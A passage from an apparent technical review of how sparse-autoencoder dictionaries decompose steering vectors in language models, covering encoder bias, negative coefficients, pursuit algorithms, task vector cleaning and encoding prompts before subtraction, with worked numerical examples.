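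The encoder's output reflects how its input differs from a typical activation. A steering vector differs mainly in lacking the default components, and a large activation of feature 4888 probably indicates that they are missing. The corrigibility vector lacks them, but so do the zero vector and almost any other mean-difference vector.

Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation makes the bias smaller in comparison, but it does not restore the default components. On ordinary text, the activation contributes about −86 to the input of feature 4888, which brings that input near zero. The corrigibility vector contributes +5.98, so making it ten times as long raises its contribution to about +60 and the feature's activation to about 149. The hallucination vector, which Mayne and colleagues also tested, contributes −7.33. Making that vector about twelve times as long would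 bring the feature to zero, but only by coincidence, and the same factor would not correct the other features.

Removing the bias does not solve the problem either, because the biases and thresholds also keep features inactive when an activation only slightly resembles their direction. Without them, any feature whose encoder row had a positive dot product with the vector would become active. That could easily be half of the 16,384 features, too many for a sparse description.

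A more general reason to distrust an encoder on unfamiliar input is that it uses a single calculation to approximate a hard search for the best short combination of features. In *AbsTopK* (2025), Zhu, Khalili and Zhu show that the usual encoders have the form of one step of a standard search algorithm, with learned numbers in place of some fixed ones. Training adjusts those numbers to work well on the model's activations, but doesn't ensure that the encoder is accurate on other kinds of vectors.

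Dorrell's experiments on GPT-2 small show such a decline on unfamiliar data. He derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, such as that no feature should be active only when some other feature is active. An autoencoder trained on English web text passed for all 14 million pairs of features he checked on that kind of text, but failed for some pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. It also failed on activations from other layers, and for more pairs the further the layer was from the one it was trained on. Dorrell did not test steering vectors, but they differ from the training data more fundamentally than French text does, because they are not activations.

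### Negative coefficients

Even an encoder without a bias problem would misread many steering vectors. If a positive prompt contains 1 unit of a feature and the matching negative prompt contains 4, the difference contains −3 units. The function $\sigma$ turns this into zero, so the feature appears to play no part.

To estimate how common this is, Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. They then looked at the 100 features with the largest average differences in either direction. Across the seven behaviours they tested, the number of these features with a negative difference ranged from 44 for survival instinct to 58 for corrigibility.

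About half of the top 100 differences are negative, so the negative differences are as large as the positive ones. This is unsurprising, because swapping the two sets of prompts would reverse the sign of every difference. Mayne and colleagues caution that these differences are only a guide to the vector's contents. But the differences fit the result for the wedding vector, which steered much better with features from its negative prompt subtracted.

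Losing half of the features would be less harmful if the other half were reliable. But a feature with a negative coefficient can also make the encoder report a different feature that is not there. A case with two dimensions and two features shows how. Let the feature directions be

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.8,\ 0.6).$$

Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the negative prompt contains 3 units of $A$ and the positive prompt contains neither feature. Then

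$$h_- = (3,\ 0), \qquad h_+ = (0,\ 0), \qquad v = h_+ - h_- = (-3,\ 0).$$

The correct description of $v$ is −3 units of $A$ and none of $B$. Now take an encoder with no bias that uses the feature directions themselves as its rows. It computes

$$A \cdot v = -3, \qquad B \cdot v = (-3)(-0.8) + 0 \cdot 0.6 = 2.4,$$

and then $\sigma$ changes −3 to 0 and keeps 2.4. The encoder reports 2.4 units of $B$, a feature that neither prompt contained, and leaves out $A$, the only feature that differed.

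The same encoder describes both prompts correctly. On the negative prompt, $A$ gets 3 and $B$ gets −2.4, which $\sigma$ sets to zero. On the positive prompt, both get zero. The mistake appears only when subtraction comes before encoding. The reconstruction from the false list is 2.4 × $B$ = (−1.92, 1.44). Its direction is roughly right, with a cosine of 0.8 to $v$, but it also moves 1.44 along the second axis, where the prompts did not differ. That is almost half the length of $v$. A more accurate encoder could not do better here, since 2.4 × $B$ is the closest match to $v$ that non-negative coefficients allow.

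Mayne and colleagues found this pattern in the corrigibility vector. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector should have a negative coefficient for it, but the encoder gave it an activation of 0.00. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but the encoder reported it as active because its cosine similarity with feature 14004 is −0.82, almost the same as in the example. Someone who relied on the encoder's list would conclude that the vector adds feature 3517, when a more natural description is that it removes feature 14004.

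Gemma Scope's encoder is more complicated than the one in the example. Its rows start out equal to the feature directions, but the two can drift apart during training. A negative cosine between two features' directions therefore makes a false activation likely but doesn't determine its size.

### Opposite features in a dictionary

These false activations require features that point away from each other, and such features are common because the autoencoder doesn't allow negative activations. A model may use one direction for both ends of a scale, such as male and female or good and bad sentiment. Without negative activations, a single feature can describe only one end, so the autoencoder needs a second feature for the other. Zhu and colleagues show that this applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

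Dorrell worked out when the split occurs in a simple case, an autoencoder that represents a single number. If the number is at its minimum more than half the time, one feature is enough. Otherwise the best solution has exactly two features, pointing in opposite directions. This fits what Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. In Gemma Scope and in their own autoencoders, dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, tend to form nearly opposite pairs.

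For each feature, Sun and colleagues looked for another whose encoder row and dictionary direction both pointed the opposite way. They scored each pair by multiplying the cosine between the encoder rows by the cosine between the dictionary directions, so exact opposites score 1. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Features 14004 and 3517, the pair in the corrigibility vector, can score at most 0.82 because one of their cosines is −0.82. They may therefore represent two related concepts rather than opposite ends of one scale.

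How serious the mistake is depends on what the two features represent. If they are the two ends of one scale, "less of the first" and "more of the second" describe the same change, so the encoder's list is incomplete but not really wrong. If they represent separate concepts whose directions happen to be nearly opposite, the list contains the wrong concept. Mayne and colleagues do not say what either feature represents, so it is hard to tell which applies to their example.

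### When the false feature becomes real

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues raise a further complication. The description "removes feature 14004" fits the way the vector was made, but a researcher can add the vector to any activation, including one that does not contain feature 14004. The two-dimensional example shows what happens then:

| Activation before steering | Activation after adding $v$ | Change in $A$ | Change in $B$ |
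|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | from 3 to 0 | none |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | from 1 to 0 | from 0 to 1.6 |
| (0, 0) | (−3, 0) | none | from 0 to 2.4 |

In the first row, the vector only removes $A$. In the last row, there is no $A$ to remove, so the vector activates $B$, which matches the encoder's output for $v$. The same vector can therefore act on different features in different prompts. Strong steering makes activating $B$ more likely, because a large enough multiple of $v$ will remove all the $A$ in an activation.

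Mayne and colleagues distinguish between a global interpretation, which holds for any activation, and a local one, which holds only for activations of a certain kind. They suspect that some steering vectors have no global interpretation, but did not test this. That would be true only if the model itself treats the two features differently. If later layers respond only to the position along the line between them, all three rows show the same intervention.

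Sun and colleagues found evidence that a direction's meaning can depend on the prompt. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards one or the other feature of an opposite pair while it continued a text. A second model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. For one pair at layer 14, the judge was undecided in only 4.7% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 79.8% when they came from other texts. For a pair at another layer, the two features followed facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features track whichever topic is current, but they can't rule out a constant, very abstract meaning. If a steering vector contains a feature whose meaning changes with the prompt, no single label will describe what the vector does in every prompt.

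### How far the result extends

Mayne and colleagues' paper is a short workshop paper, and most of its evidence comes from one vector. The appendix repeats the main measurements for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. All seven vectors were shorter than the activations on ordinary text, and features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven. The lower-ranked features differ somewhat. For example, feature 4107 ranks third for the vector that favours immediate rewards, with an activation of 28.95, but is not among the zero vector's top five.

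But the seven vectors all come from the same model, layer, autoencoder and type of multiple-choice prompt. Prompts that differ in more than one letter could give longer vectors, which the bias would distort less. The algebra applies to any mean-difference vector but doesn't determine how large the distortion is. The paper also contains only one worked example of a pair of features with a false activation, and gives no estimate of how many features in a typical list are false.

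Mayne and colleagues suggest that the two faults may explain why earlier researchers found irrelevant features and poor reconstructions. The faults can't fully explain the results for the wedding vector, because Conmy and Nanda encoded the positive prompt rather than the difference. Their rebuilt vector must have steered poorly for other reasons, including reconstruction error.

Another possible weakness is that the autoencoder was trained on the original Gemma 2 2B, while the steering vector came from the version trained to follow instructions. Google DeepMind's next collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), removes this mismatch for the Gemma 3 models by training the autoencoders further on conversations for use with the instruction-tuned models. The paper cites earlier results in which most features carried over from one version of a model to the other, so the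 mismatch was probably not the main problem.

The new collection also penalises features that are active very often, which may reduce the number of opposite pairs. Its encoders otherwise work the same way. They use JumpReLU, allow no negative activations, and have the decoder's bias merged into the encoder's, so both faults should recur when someone encodes a steering vector with them.

Zhu and colleagues changed the rule that causes the second fault. Their design, AbsTopK, keeps the activations furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, so one feature can describe both ends of a scale. In their example, a feature activates positively on "man" and negatively on "woman". If the encoder in the two-dimensional case kept one activation by this rule, it would correctly keep −3 for $A$ rather than 2.4 for $B$. If it kept both, it would count the same difference twice.

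They compared the designs by steering two models towards safer answers, at two layers each. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, AbsTopK features came within one point of mean-difference vectors and scored 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than JumpReLU features. The gains are small, and the test measures only how well single features steer, so it doesn't show how well the encoder decomposes a vector.

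AbsTopK still has an encoder bias, which in Zhu and colleagues' derivation replaces a term that subtracts the centre of the activations. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's already removes that centre, so the encoder would still add a bias that the difference doesn't need. Allowing negative activations would therefore not be enough to make the encoder suitable for steering vectors. It also does not guarantee a unique set of active features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different features.

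The remaining options are to search the dictionary without the encoder, to encode each prompt before subtracting (as Mayne and colleagues propose), or to train a new autoencoder on differences. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new autoencoder without the decoder's bias or the usual centring of the data.

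## Can a better algorithm find the right features in an existing dictionary?

Both faults that Mayne and colleagues identified, the unsuitable bias and the ban on negative coefficients, are in the encoder, and a researcher can use the dictionary without it. Lewis Smith described how in April 2024, in the same Google DeepMind progress update as Conmy and Nanda's study of the anger and wedding vectors. The researcher keeps the trained dictionary and replaces the encoder with a search algorithm that chooses the features and their coefficients. Smith called this inference-time optimisation because the algorithm works out the coefficients separately for each new vector.

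*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the encoder's single calculation as trading some precision for speed. Speed matters when encoding millions of activations, but a researcher with one steering vector can use a slower search.

### Searching for a short sum

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, state the problem formally. For a vector $v$ and a limit of $k$ features, they look for the coefficients that solve

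$$\min_{c}\ \Big\|v - \sum_i c_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ different from zero.}$$

This is the standard sparse approximation problem. To compare a search fairly with an encoder, they require every $c_i$ to be non-negative. No known algorithm solves the problem exactly in reasonable time for large dictionaries. A dictionary with 16,384 features, like the one Mayne and colleagues used, contains about $10^{19}$ sets of five features.

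Practical algorithms therefore pick one feature at a time. The simplest is matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It keeps track of a residual $r$, the part of the vector that the chosen features do not yet account for, and starts with $r = v$. At each step it computes the dot product of $r$ with every feature direction, takes the feature $i$ whose dot product is furthest from zero, and updates

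$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_i \cdot r)\, d_i,$$

where every $d_i$ has length 1. The new residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the proof of this, along with a proof that the sum converges to the best approximation the dictionary allows if the algorithm runs long enough.

The earlier vector $v = (4, 2)$, with four parts anger and two parts exclamation marks, can be decomposed using a dictionary with three features: anger (1, 0), exclamation marks (0, 1) and shouting (0.8, 0.6). Its dot products with them are 4, 2 and 4.4, so matching pursuit starts with 4.4 units of shouting, which leaves the residual (0.48, −0.64). The dot product furthest from zero is now −0.64, for exclamation marks. The first step added too many exclamation marks along with the shouting, so the second step removes some.

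Matching pursuit never revises the 4.4 units of shouting, even though the best amount changes once it adds a second feature. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the coefficients of all chosen features together after each new choice. It solves a least-squares problem, which makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen feature. In the example, this gives 5 units of shouting and −1 of exclamation marks, which add up to exactly (4, 2).

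### Gradient pursuit

Smith recommends gradient pursuit, which replaces the exact recalculation with one well-chosen adjustment. The exact recalculation uses matrix operations that run poorly on the chips used for language models, and the DeepMind researchers wanted to run the search inside the model as it processed text. Someone decomposing a single steering vector doesn't have this problem and could use the exact version.

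Gradient pursuit uses the dot products it has already computed. Let $g_i = d_i \cdot r$ for the features chosen so far, including the newest, and $g_i = 0$ for all others. Up to a constant factor, this is the direction in which changing the coefficients reduces the squared error fastest. If the coefficients move along $g$ by a step size $\eta$, the sum of features moves by $\eta u$, where $u = \sum_i g_i d_i$. The new squared error is

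$$\|r - \eta u\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\eta\,(u \cdot r) + \eta^2\,(u \cdot u).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best step size, and the update follows:

$$\eta = \frac{u \cdot r}{u \cdot u}, \qquad c \leftarrow \max(c + \eta g,\ 0).$$

The maximum clips any coefficient that has become negative back to zero. Smith's code also picks the feature with the largest positive dot product instead of the one furthest from zero. These two changes turn a signed search into a non-negative one. Each algorithm gives a different description of $v = (4, 2)$ after two steps:

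| Algorithm | Coefficients | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, signed | 4.4 shouting, −0.64 exclamation marks | 0.48 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, signed | 5 shouting, −1 exclamation marks | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, non-negative | 3.33 shouting, 1.33 anger | 0 |
| Gradient pursuit, non-negative | 4.4 shouting, 0.48 anger | 0.64 |

A third step of gradient pursuit adds no new feature, but it lowers the weight on shouting from 4.4 to 4.02 and shortens the residual to 0.51. Further steps slowly approach the exact non-negative answer. None of the algorithms finds four parts anger and two parts exclamation marks, because they all start with shouting, the best single match.

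### Results on ordinary activations

Smith tested gradient pursuit on activations, not steering vectors. With the same number of active features, it preserved clearly more of the information a model uses for its predictions than the encoder did. A dictionary of random directions performed very poorly, so the improvement depends on the trained dictionary as well as the better search.

Smith compared the two methods' activations for one interpretable feature in an autoencoder with about 40 active features per token. The methods largely agreed where the feature was strongly present, but their values were barely correlated where it was weak, and gradient pursuit often chose other features there. The strongest features in a list are therefore more trustworthy than the weakest, at least for activations. A few features that Smith inspected by hand looked equally interpretable under both methods.

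More surprisingly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, for a sum of only 10 features, a dictionary from an autoencoder with about 100 active features works better than one from an autoencoder trained to use about 10. The sparsest autoencoder may therefore not have the best dictionary for a short description of a steering vector.

The main objection to a powerful search is that it could find features the model can't use. Researchers at Anthropic have argued that a model is unlikely to run an iterative search inside its own layers. If only such a search can detect a feature in an activation, the model probably can't use that feature. An encoder has an advantage here because it finds only what a simple linear test can detect. Smith considers the concern important but less serious when the dictionary comes from an ordinary autoencoder, because an encoder has already had to detect each feature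 in training. Even so, the model may not detect a feature in this particular vector even if it can detect that feature in general.

### What happens to negative coefficients

Discarding the encoder removes its bias, so a vector of zeros now gets no features. Negative coefficients remain a problem unless the researcher also permits them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the features are $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (-0.8, 0.6)$, and the vector $v = (-3, 0)$ comes from a negative prompt with 3 units of $A$.

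The dot products are −3 for $A$ and 2.4 for $B$, so non-negative gradient pursuit can only choose $B$. This gives $u = 2.4B = (-1.92, 1.44)$ and a step size of 5.76 / 5.76 = 1, so $B$ gets a coefficient of 2.4. The residual is (−1.08, −1.44), with length 1.8, compared with 3 for the original vector. Its dot product is −1.08 with $A$ and 0 with $B$, so no permitted choice can improve the result. The method therefore returns the same false 2.4 units of $B$ as the encoder.

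The signed version compares 3 with 2.4, chooses $A$ with a coefficient of −3, and leaves no residual. (Anyone who copies Smith's code for matching pursuit should change one line. It takes the coefficient from a list of absolute values, which would give +3 here and double the error. His gradient pursuit code doesn't have this problem, but it forbids negative coefficients.)

A residual of 1.8 out of 3 would warn a careful reader that something is missing, but the residual can be much smaller relative to the vector. Suppose the negative prompt contains 3 units of $A$ and the positive prompt contains 3 units of $B$, so that $v = 3B - 3A = (-5.4, 1.8)$. The non-negative search now returns only 5.4 units of $B$. The residual again has length 1.8, but this is only 10% of the vector's squared length. The list looks nearly complete, although it omits the decrease in $A$ and overstates the increase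 in $B$.

Mayne and colleagues consider negative coefficients the more fundamental difficulty because a search algorithm handles the unfamiliar input but still has to resolve pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions.

Signed coefficients also need more careful interpretation. A feature's name describes what happens when the feature is present, and a coefficient of −3 may do more than remove it. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) steers with signed sums picked by a similar greedy method. It treats success as evidence that a few dictionary directions can produce a useful intervention, but not that any one feature represents a single meaningful concept.

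### Why several decompositions can fit

The table for $v = (4, 2)$ contains two exact answers, and the recipe for the vector is a third. The vector equals 4 anger + 2 exclamation marks, 5 shouting − 1 exclamation marks, and 3.33 shouting + 1.33 anger. Each description uses two features and leaves no residual, so we can't choose between them by accuracy or sparsity. However, a researcher who wanted the anger without the punctuation would subtract exclamation marks after reading the first description, but might conclude from the second that the vector already suppressed them.

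In this example the three features lie in one plane, so a combination of any two can replace the third. Exact coincidences of this kind are rare among directions with thousands of dimensions, but near coincidences are common. Feature splitting produces many variants of one concept, and because activations cannot be negative, a dictionary also contains pairs of features that point in opposite directions.

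Mathematicians have worked out how much overlap a search can tolerate. They measure it by the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary. As Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, explain, orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to recover the right $k$ features of an exact sum if

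$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}.$$

They show that the limit rises towards $1/k$ when the coefficients fall off steeply from the largest to the smallest, and that no guarantee based on $\mu$ alone can do better. For a sum of five features, the ordinary limit is 0.11 and the relaxed one approaches 0.2. The dictionary behind the corrigibility vector contains a pair with a cosine of −0.82, so $\mu$ is at least 0.82. Under either condition, the search is therefore guaranteed to succeed only when there is a single feature to find ($k = 1$).

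Banning negative coefficients does not improve this guarantee. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) proves that, for dictionaries that meet one further condition, a non-negative description is unique if it has fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ features, which is the ordinary limit rearranged.

These are worst-case results. A pair of badly overlapping features isn't a problem for a vector that involves neither of them, and greedy searches often succeed even when no theorem guarantees it. But the corrigibility vector does involve the pair with the cosine of −0.82.

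A differently built dictionary can provide stronger guarantees. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each feature direction may use only a small, fixed set of the activation's dimensions. If those sets overlap little enough and the weights within them are fairly even, no two different sums of a few features can produce the same activation. The theorem assumes no noise, a condition that real activations never meet. Of the search methods the paper compares on these dictionaries, orthogonal matching pursuit improves the reconstruction most. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the autoencoder's encoder, so training fits the dictionary to the search. Both approaches require training a new autoencoder.

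Even if there were a unique answer, it would apply to only one dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights. With 131,000 features each, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Repeating a search with a second dictionary is an easy way to find out which parts of a decomposition depend on the random starting weights.

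### Refusal and sycophancy in Phi-3 Mini

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried gradient pursuit on real steering vectors in 2024. It used Phi-3 Mini, an open Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, because smaller models with public autoencoders did not refuse harmful requests reliably. The researchers trained their own autoencoders on conversations and instructions, some of them generated by Phi-3 Mini.

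The researchers started with a refusal vector and used gradient pursuit to approximate it as a sum of very few features at layer 16. Two features were enough to control refusals about as well as the original vector or better, without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four features gave the best results overall and came close to a vector that the researchers had optimised directly to control refusals. They judged both features in the two-feature sum to be related to refusal, based on the texts that activated them most, and one of them responded mostly to apologies.

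Two other methods found the same pair of features. The first, FISTA, adjusts all coefficients together while penalising their total size. The researchers tuned the penalty until only two features remained. The second encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately, subtracted the average feature activations, and kept the two features with the largest differences.

FISTA and gradient pursuit worked on the same vector, so their agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on greedy selection. The comparison of prompts is stronger evidence because it did not use the vector, though all three methods relied on the same dictionary.

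The researchers had doubts about their own results. They inferred the refusal vector indirectly, so it may not have been the best one to reconstruct. Results got worse when they used more or fewer features, and the safety scores came from a single classifier model on 100 samples. They also trained several groups of autoencoders and reported the group and layer that gave the best reconstruction, so some of the improvement over the original vector could be luck.

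*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* used autoencoders trained on web text to decompose a refusal vector in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a much smaller model than Phi-3 Mini, and found no sparse, interpretable reconstruction. The feature most closely related to refusal was too general and steered the model less well than the vector did. The researchers concluded that the dictionary either lacked the relevant concepts or spread them over many features, and then trained a new autoencoder on conversations. A better search algorithm cannot fix this, because it can only combine features already in the dictionary. The Phi-3 Mini dictionary plausibly had usable refusal features because it was trained on instructions, although the models also differ.

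*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why two features might be sufficient. It compared the features behind several categories of refusal and found a core that many of them share, plus a long tail of features for particular styles. Steering vectors for these categories had similar effects even though their directions differed. A sum of only a few features that includes part of the core could control whether the model refuses, while leaving out most of what determines how it phrases the refusal.

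The sycophancy vector was harder to reconstruct. The Phi-3 Mini researchers built it at layer 20 from multiple-choice answers and tested it on a prompt from a user who thinks everyone should eat candy for every meal. Without steering, the model disagreed. With the original vector, it agreed and said, in slightly broken English, that eating candy at every meal was in line with good dietary practice. At a slightly higher steering strength, the answer became nonsense.

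Steering with the sum of three features found by gradient pursuit produced answers such as "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea", which open agreeably but don't agree with the user. At higher strengths, its answers began to contradict themselves, while the original vector produced pure nonsense. This behavior fits the fact that none of the three features concerned flattery.

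One of those features was most active on the correct answer to MMLU questions 56.1% of the time, not far below the model's own score of 68.8%, even though its top texts suggested that it responds to repeated phrases. Three other features did equally well. The result did not hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The evidence doesn't settle whether the feature tracks correct answers in some formats. If it does, its presence in a sycophancy vector would make sense, because sycophantic answers in the training questions differ from other answers in factual accuracy.

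The researchers repeated the sycophancy experiment on Google's Gemma and Gemma 2 and found no sparse combination of features that reproduced the steering. They also tried vectors from a method that searches for directions with large effects on the model, without using contrasting prompts. One such vector made Phi-3 Mini begin its answers with an asterisk. Gradient pursuit described this vector with two features, one of which responded to worked solutions to word problems. Steering with that feature alone only made the model output "NO" and then break down. The researchers called these last results weak and did not plan to continue.

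### Task vector cleaning

Kharlapenko and colleagues had similar problems with task vectors and changed the goal of the search. A task vector is the average activation at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small", and researchers add it at the arrow of a new prompt. Unlike a mean-difference vector, it is usually computed without subtraction, so it still contains the default components.

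In Gemma 1 2B, passing a task vector through the encoder activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had a noticeably weaker effect than the original. Gradient pursuit could not reproduce the effect with a small number of features either. Earlier experiments by the same researchers on Phi-3 Mini suggest a reason. In some cases, the first 30 or so features that gradient pursuit picked were dense, meaning they are active on most tokens. If the default components make up much of a task vector's length, an algorithm that minimises the residual has to fit them first, whether or not they affect the task.

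Their alternative, task vector cleaning, judges a set of coefficients by what the resulting vector does. It has the following steps:

1. Encode the task vector and use the feature activations as starting coefficients $\theta$.
2. Decode $\theta$ into a new vector, add it at the arrow of 24 prompts without worked examples, and measure the model's loss on the correct answers.
3. Change $\theta$ slightly to reduce the total

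$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|.$$

4. Repeat until the number of active features has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

The first term is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. The second term shrinks coefficients towards zero if they contribute little, as the penalty in autoencoder training does. The researchers tested the final vector on another 24 prompts. In Gemma 1 2B, the procedure stopped after 100 to 200 rounds, which took about 40 seconds.

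Cleaning depends on the starting coefficients, and random ones did not work in the Phi-3 Mini experiments. The researchers describe the cleaned vector as confined to the 10 to 100 dimensions that the starting features span. Cleaning can therefore remove features that the encoder wrongly activated, but it is unlikely to recover one that the encoder wrongly set to zero.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared cleaning with the original vectors, the plain encoder, and gradient pursuit with 5 and with 20 features. Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features while largely preserving the effect on task loss. In many cases, the cleaned vector worked better than the original. Gradient pursuit rarely improved on the original and almost always did worse than cleaning. Cleaning also worked better on autoencoders with more active features per token, similar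 to the finding about dictionaries for gradient pursuit.

The comparison favours cleaning because it is the only method that uses the task loss to choose coefficients, and the methods are also scored on task loss. Testing on new prompts rules out memorised answers but does not remove this advantage. Gradient pursuit is optimised to match the whole vector, so its poor score may mean that most of the vector's length has little to do with the task.

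### Task-execution features

Cleaning left a recognisable kind of feature, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call a task-execution feature. In ordinary text, it activates where an example of the task appears, most strongly on the token just before the answer. A feature for antonyms, for instance, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with worked examples, 89.8% of these features' total activation falls on the arrows.

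The researchers then steered with single features on prompts for tasks including antonyms, capitals, verb tenses and translation. Most of the features that strongly helped one task had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation was an exception, because several translation tasks shared a general feature for moving from English to a foreign language and needed another feature to specify which language.

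The names of these features can still be too narrow. The feature for the task of changing present-tense verbs to past tense was most active wherever a past-tense verb was likely to come next, whether or not a present-tense verb came before it. "Write a past-tense verb next" describes it better than "change this verb to the past", although both descriptions predict the same behaviour on the task's prompts.

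Features that perform an operation also appear in other dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looked for them in three kinds of autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, using 50,000 examples for each of four tasks that the model has to infer from the prompt. It spread each task's examples over 1,000 families of prompts to distinguish features tied to a reusable operation from those that respond to incidental words.

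### Explaining a vector or building a new one

The task loss in cleaning does not include the original vector, so once the procedure has started, it can move to any combination of the available features that makes the model perform the task. A result that outperforms the original vector is useful for steering, but it suggests that the features may not explain the original, because a faithful copy should have the same effect. In an earlier account of the method, the researchers rated its faithfulness to the original vector as low.

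They also pointed to a possible illusion: an optimised direction can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use, even though its features may look interpretable. Some results from Phi-3 Mini could reflect either this illusion or the model's usual mechanism. Cleaned vectors worked in much earlier layers than the originals did. The features in those early layers were less interpretable, but adding the cleaned vector there produced many of the familiar task features in later layers. The cleaned vector apparently triggered the model's usual mechanism from a layer where the original vector could not.

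Equal effects would not be enough to identify the original vector's contents either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from the fact that, for small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output scores is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities. If $J$ maps some other vector $v_0$ to zero, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

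so adding $v_0$ changes the vector and leaves its effect alone. In the experiments, two methods of building a sentiment vector for Llama 3.1 8B gave directions with a cosine of −0.54 but nearly equal sentiment scores. That case is less decisive than it looks, since scores would also be equal if neither vector had much influence at the strength tested. The algebra doesn't depend on it. A search that checks only the output has no way to tell $v$ from $v + v_0$, and the penalty in cleaning will favour whichever has the cheaper description.

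Two later papers adjust coefficients in order to get a better vector. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) splits a task vector into a part for recognising a familiar task and a part for learning the pairs in the prompt. Optimising the weights of the two parts improved performance, so the best weights were not those of the original vector. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does without an original vector. It specifies the outputs it wants and approximates their cost by a quadratic function of the feature coefficients $z$,

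$$\tilde{J}(z) = t^{\top} z + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z^{\top} Q z.$$

For a chosen set $S$ of features, the best coefficients are $z_S = -Q_{SS}^{-1} t_S$. This is a least-squares solution like the one in orthogonal matching pursuit, except that the target is a change in the model's output, so the coefficients don't describe the contents of an existing vector. Cleaning takes its candidate features from an existing vector, as pursuit does, but sets their coefficients by their effect on the output, as this method does.

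The evidence for cleaning as an explanation is mostly about the features themselves. They came from encoding the vector, they are active at the right moment in ordinary text, and most of them improve only the task they came from. We can reasonably conclude that the original vector contains features sufficient for the task, but the final coefficients are much weaker evidence of how strongly it contains them.

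Cleaning also discards information that someone checking a steering vector may need. Suppose an honesty vector contains one feature for honest answers and another for a cautious tone. If the loss measures only honesty, and caution does not affect it, the penalty will remove the cautious-tone feature from the list, even though that feature would still be in the vector and change the model's answers.

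## Does it help to encode each prompt first, or to train a dictionary on differences?

Gradient pursuit and task vector cleaning both start from a finished vector. The person who made the vector usually still has the prompts, which contain information that subtraction destroys. The simplest way to use that information, as Mayne and colleagues proposed, is to encode each prompt's activation first and then subtract the feature activations. A more laborious option is to subtract first, as usual, but train a new autoencoder on the differences so that they are no longer unfamiliar input.

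### Encoding before subtracting

In the two-dimensional example, with the features $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the encoder described each prompt correctly. It found 3 units of $A$ on the negative prompt and neither feature on the positive one. Subtracting the results gives

$$(0,\ 0) - (3,\ 0) = (-3,\ 0),$$

or −3 units of $A$ and none of $B$, which is the correct description.

Encoding the prompts separately also solves the harder case, in which the negative prompt contains 3 units of $A$ and the positive prompt contains 3 units of $B$. It gives 3 for $A$ on the negative prompt and 3 for $B$ on the positive prompt, so the difference is $3B - 3A$. A non-negative search of the finished vector returned 5.4 units of $B$ and missed $A$.

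The prompts can also show which of several equally good decompositions to prefer. One exact description of the anger vector was 5 units of shouting minus 1 of exclamation marks. A feature can get a negative coefficient here only if it is more active on the negative prompts. If the calm prompts contain no exclamation marks, we can rule out that description.

The cost is a second reconstruction error. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error $\varepsilon(x)$:

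$$x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x).$$

Averaging over the positive and the negative prompts and subtracting gives

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}\, \Delta f + \Delta\varepsilon,$$

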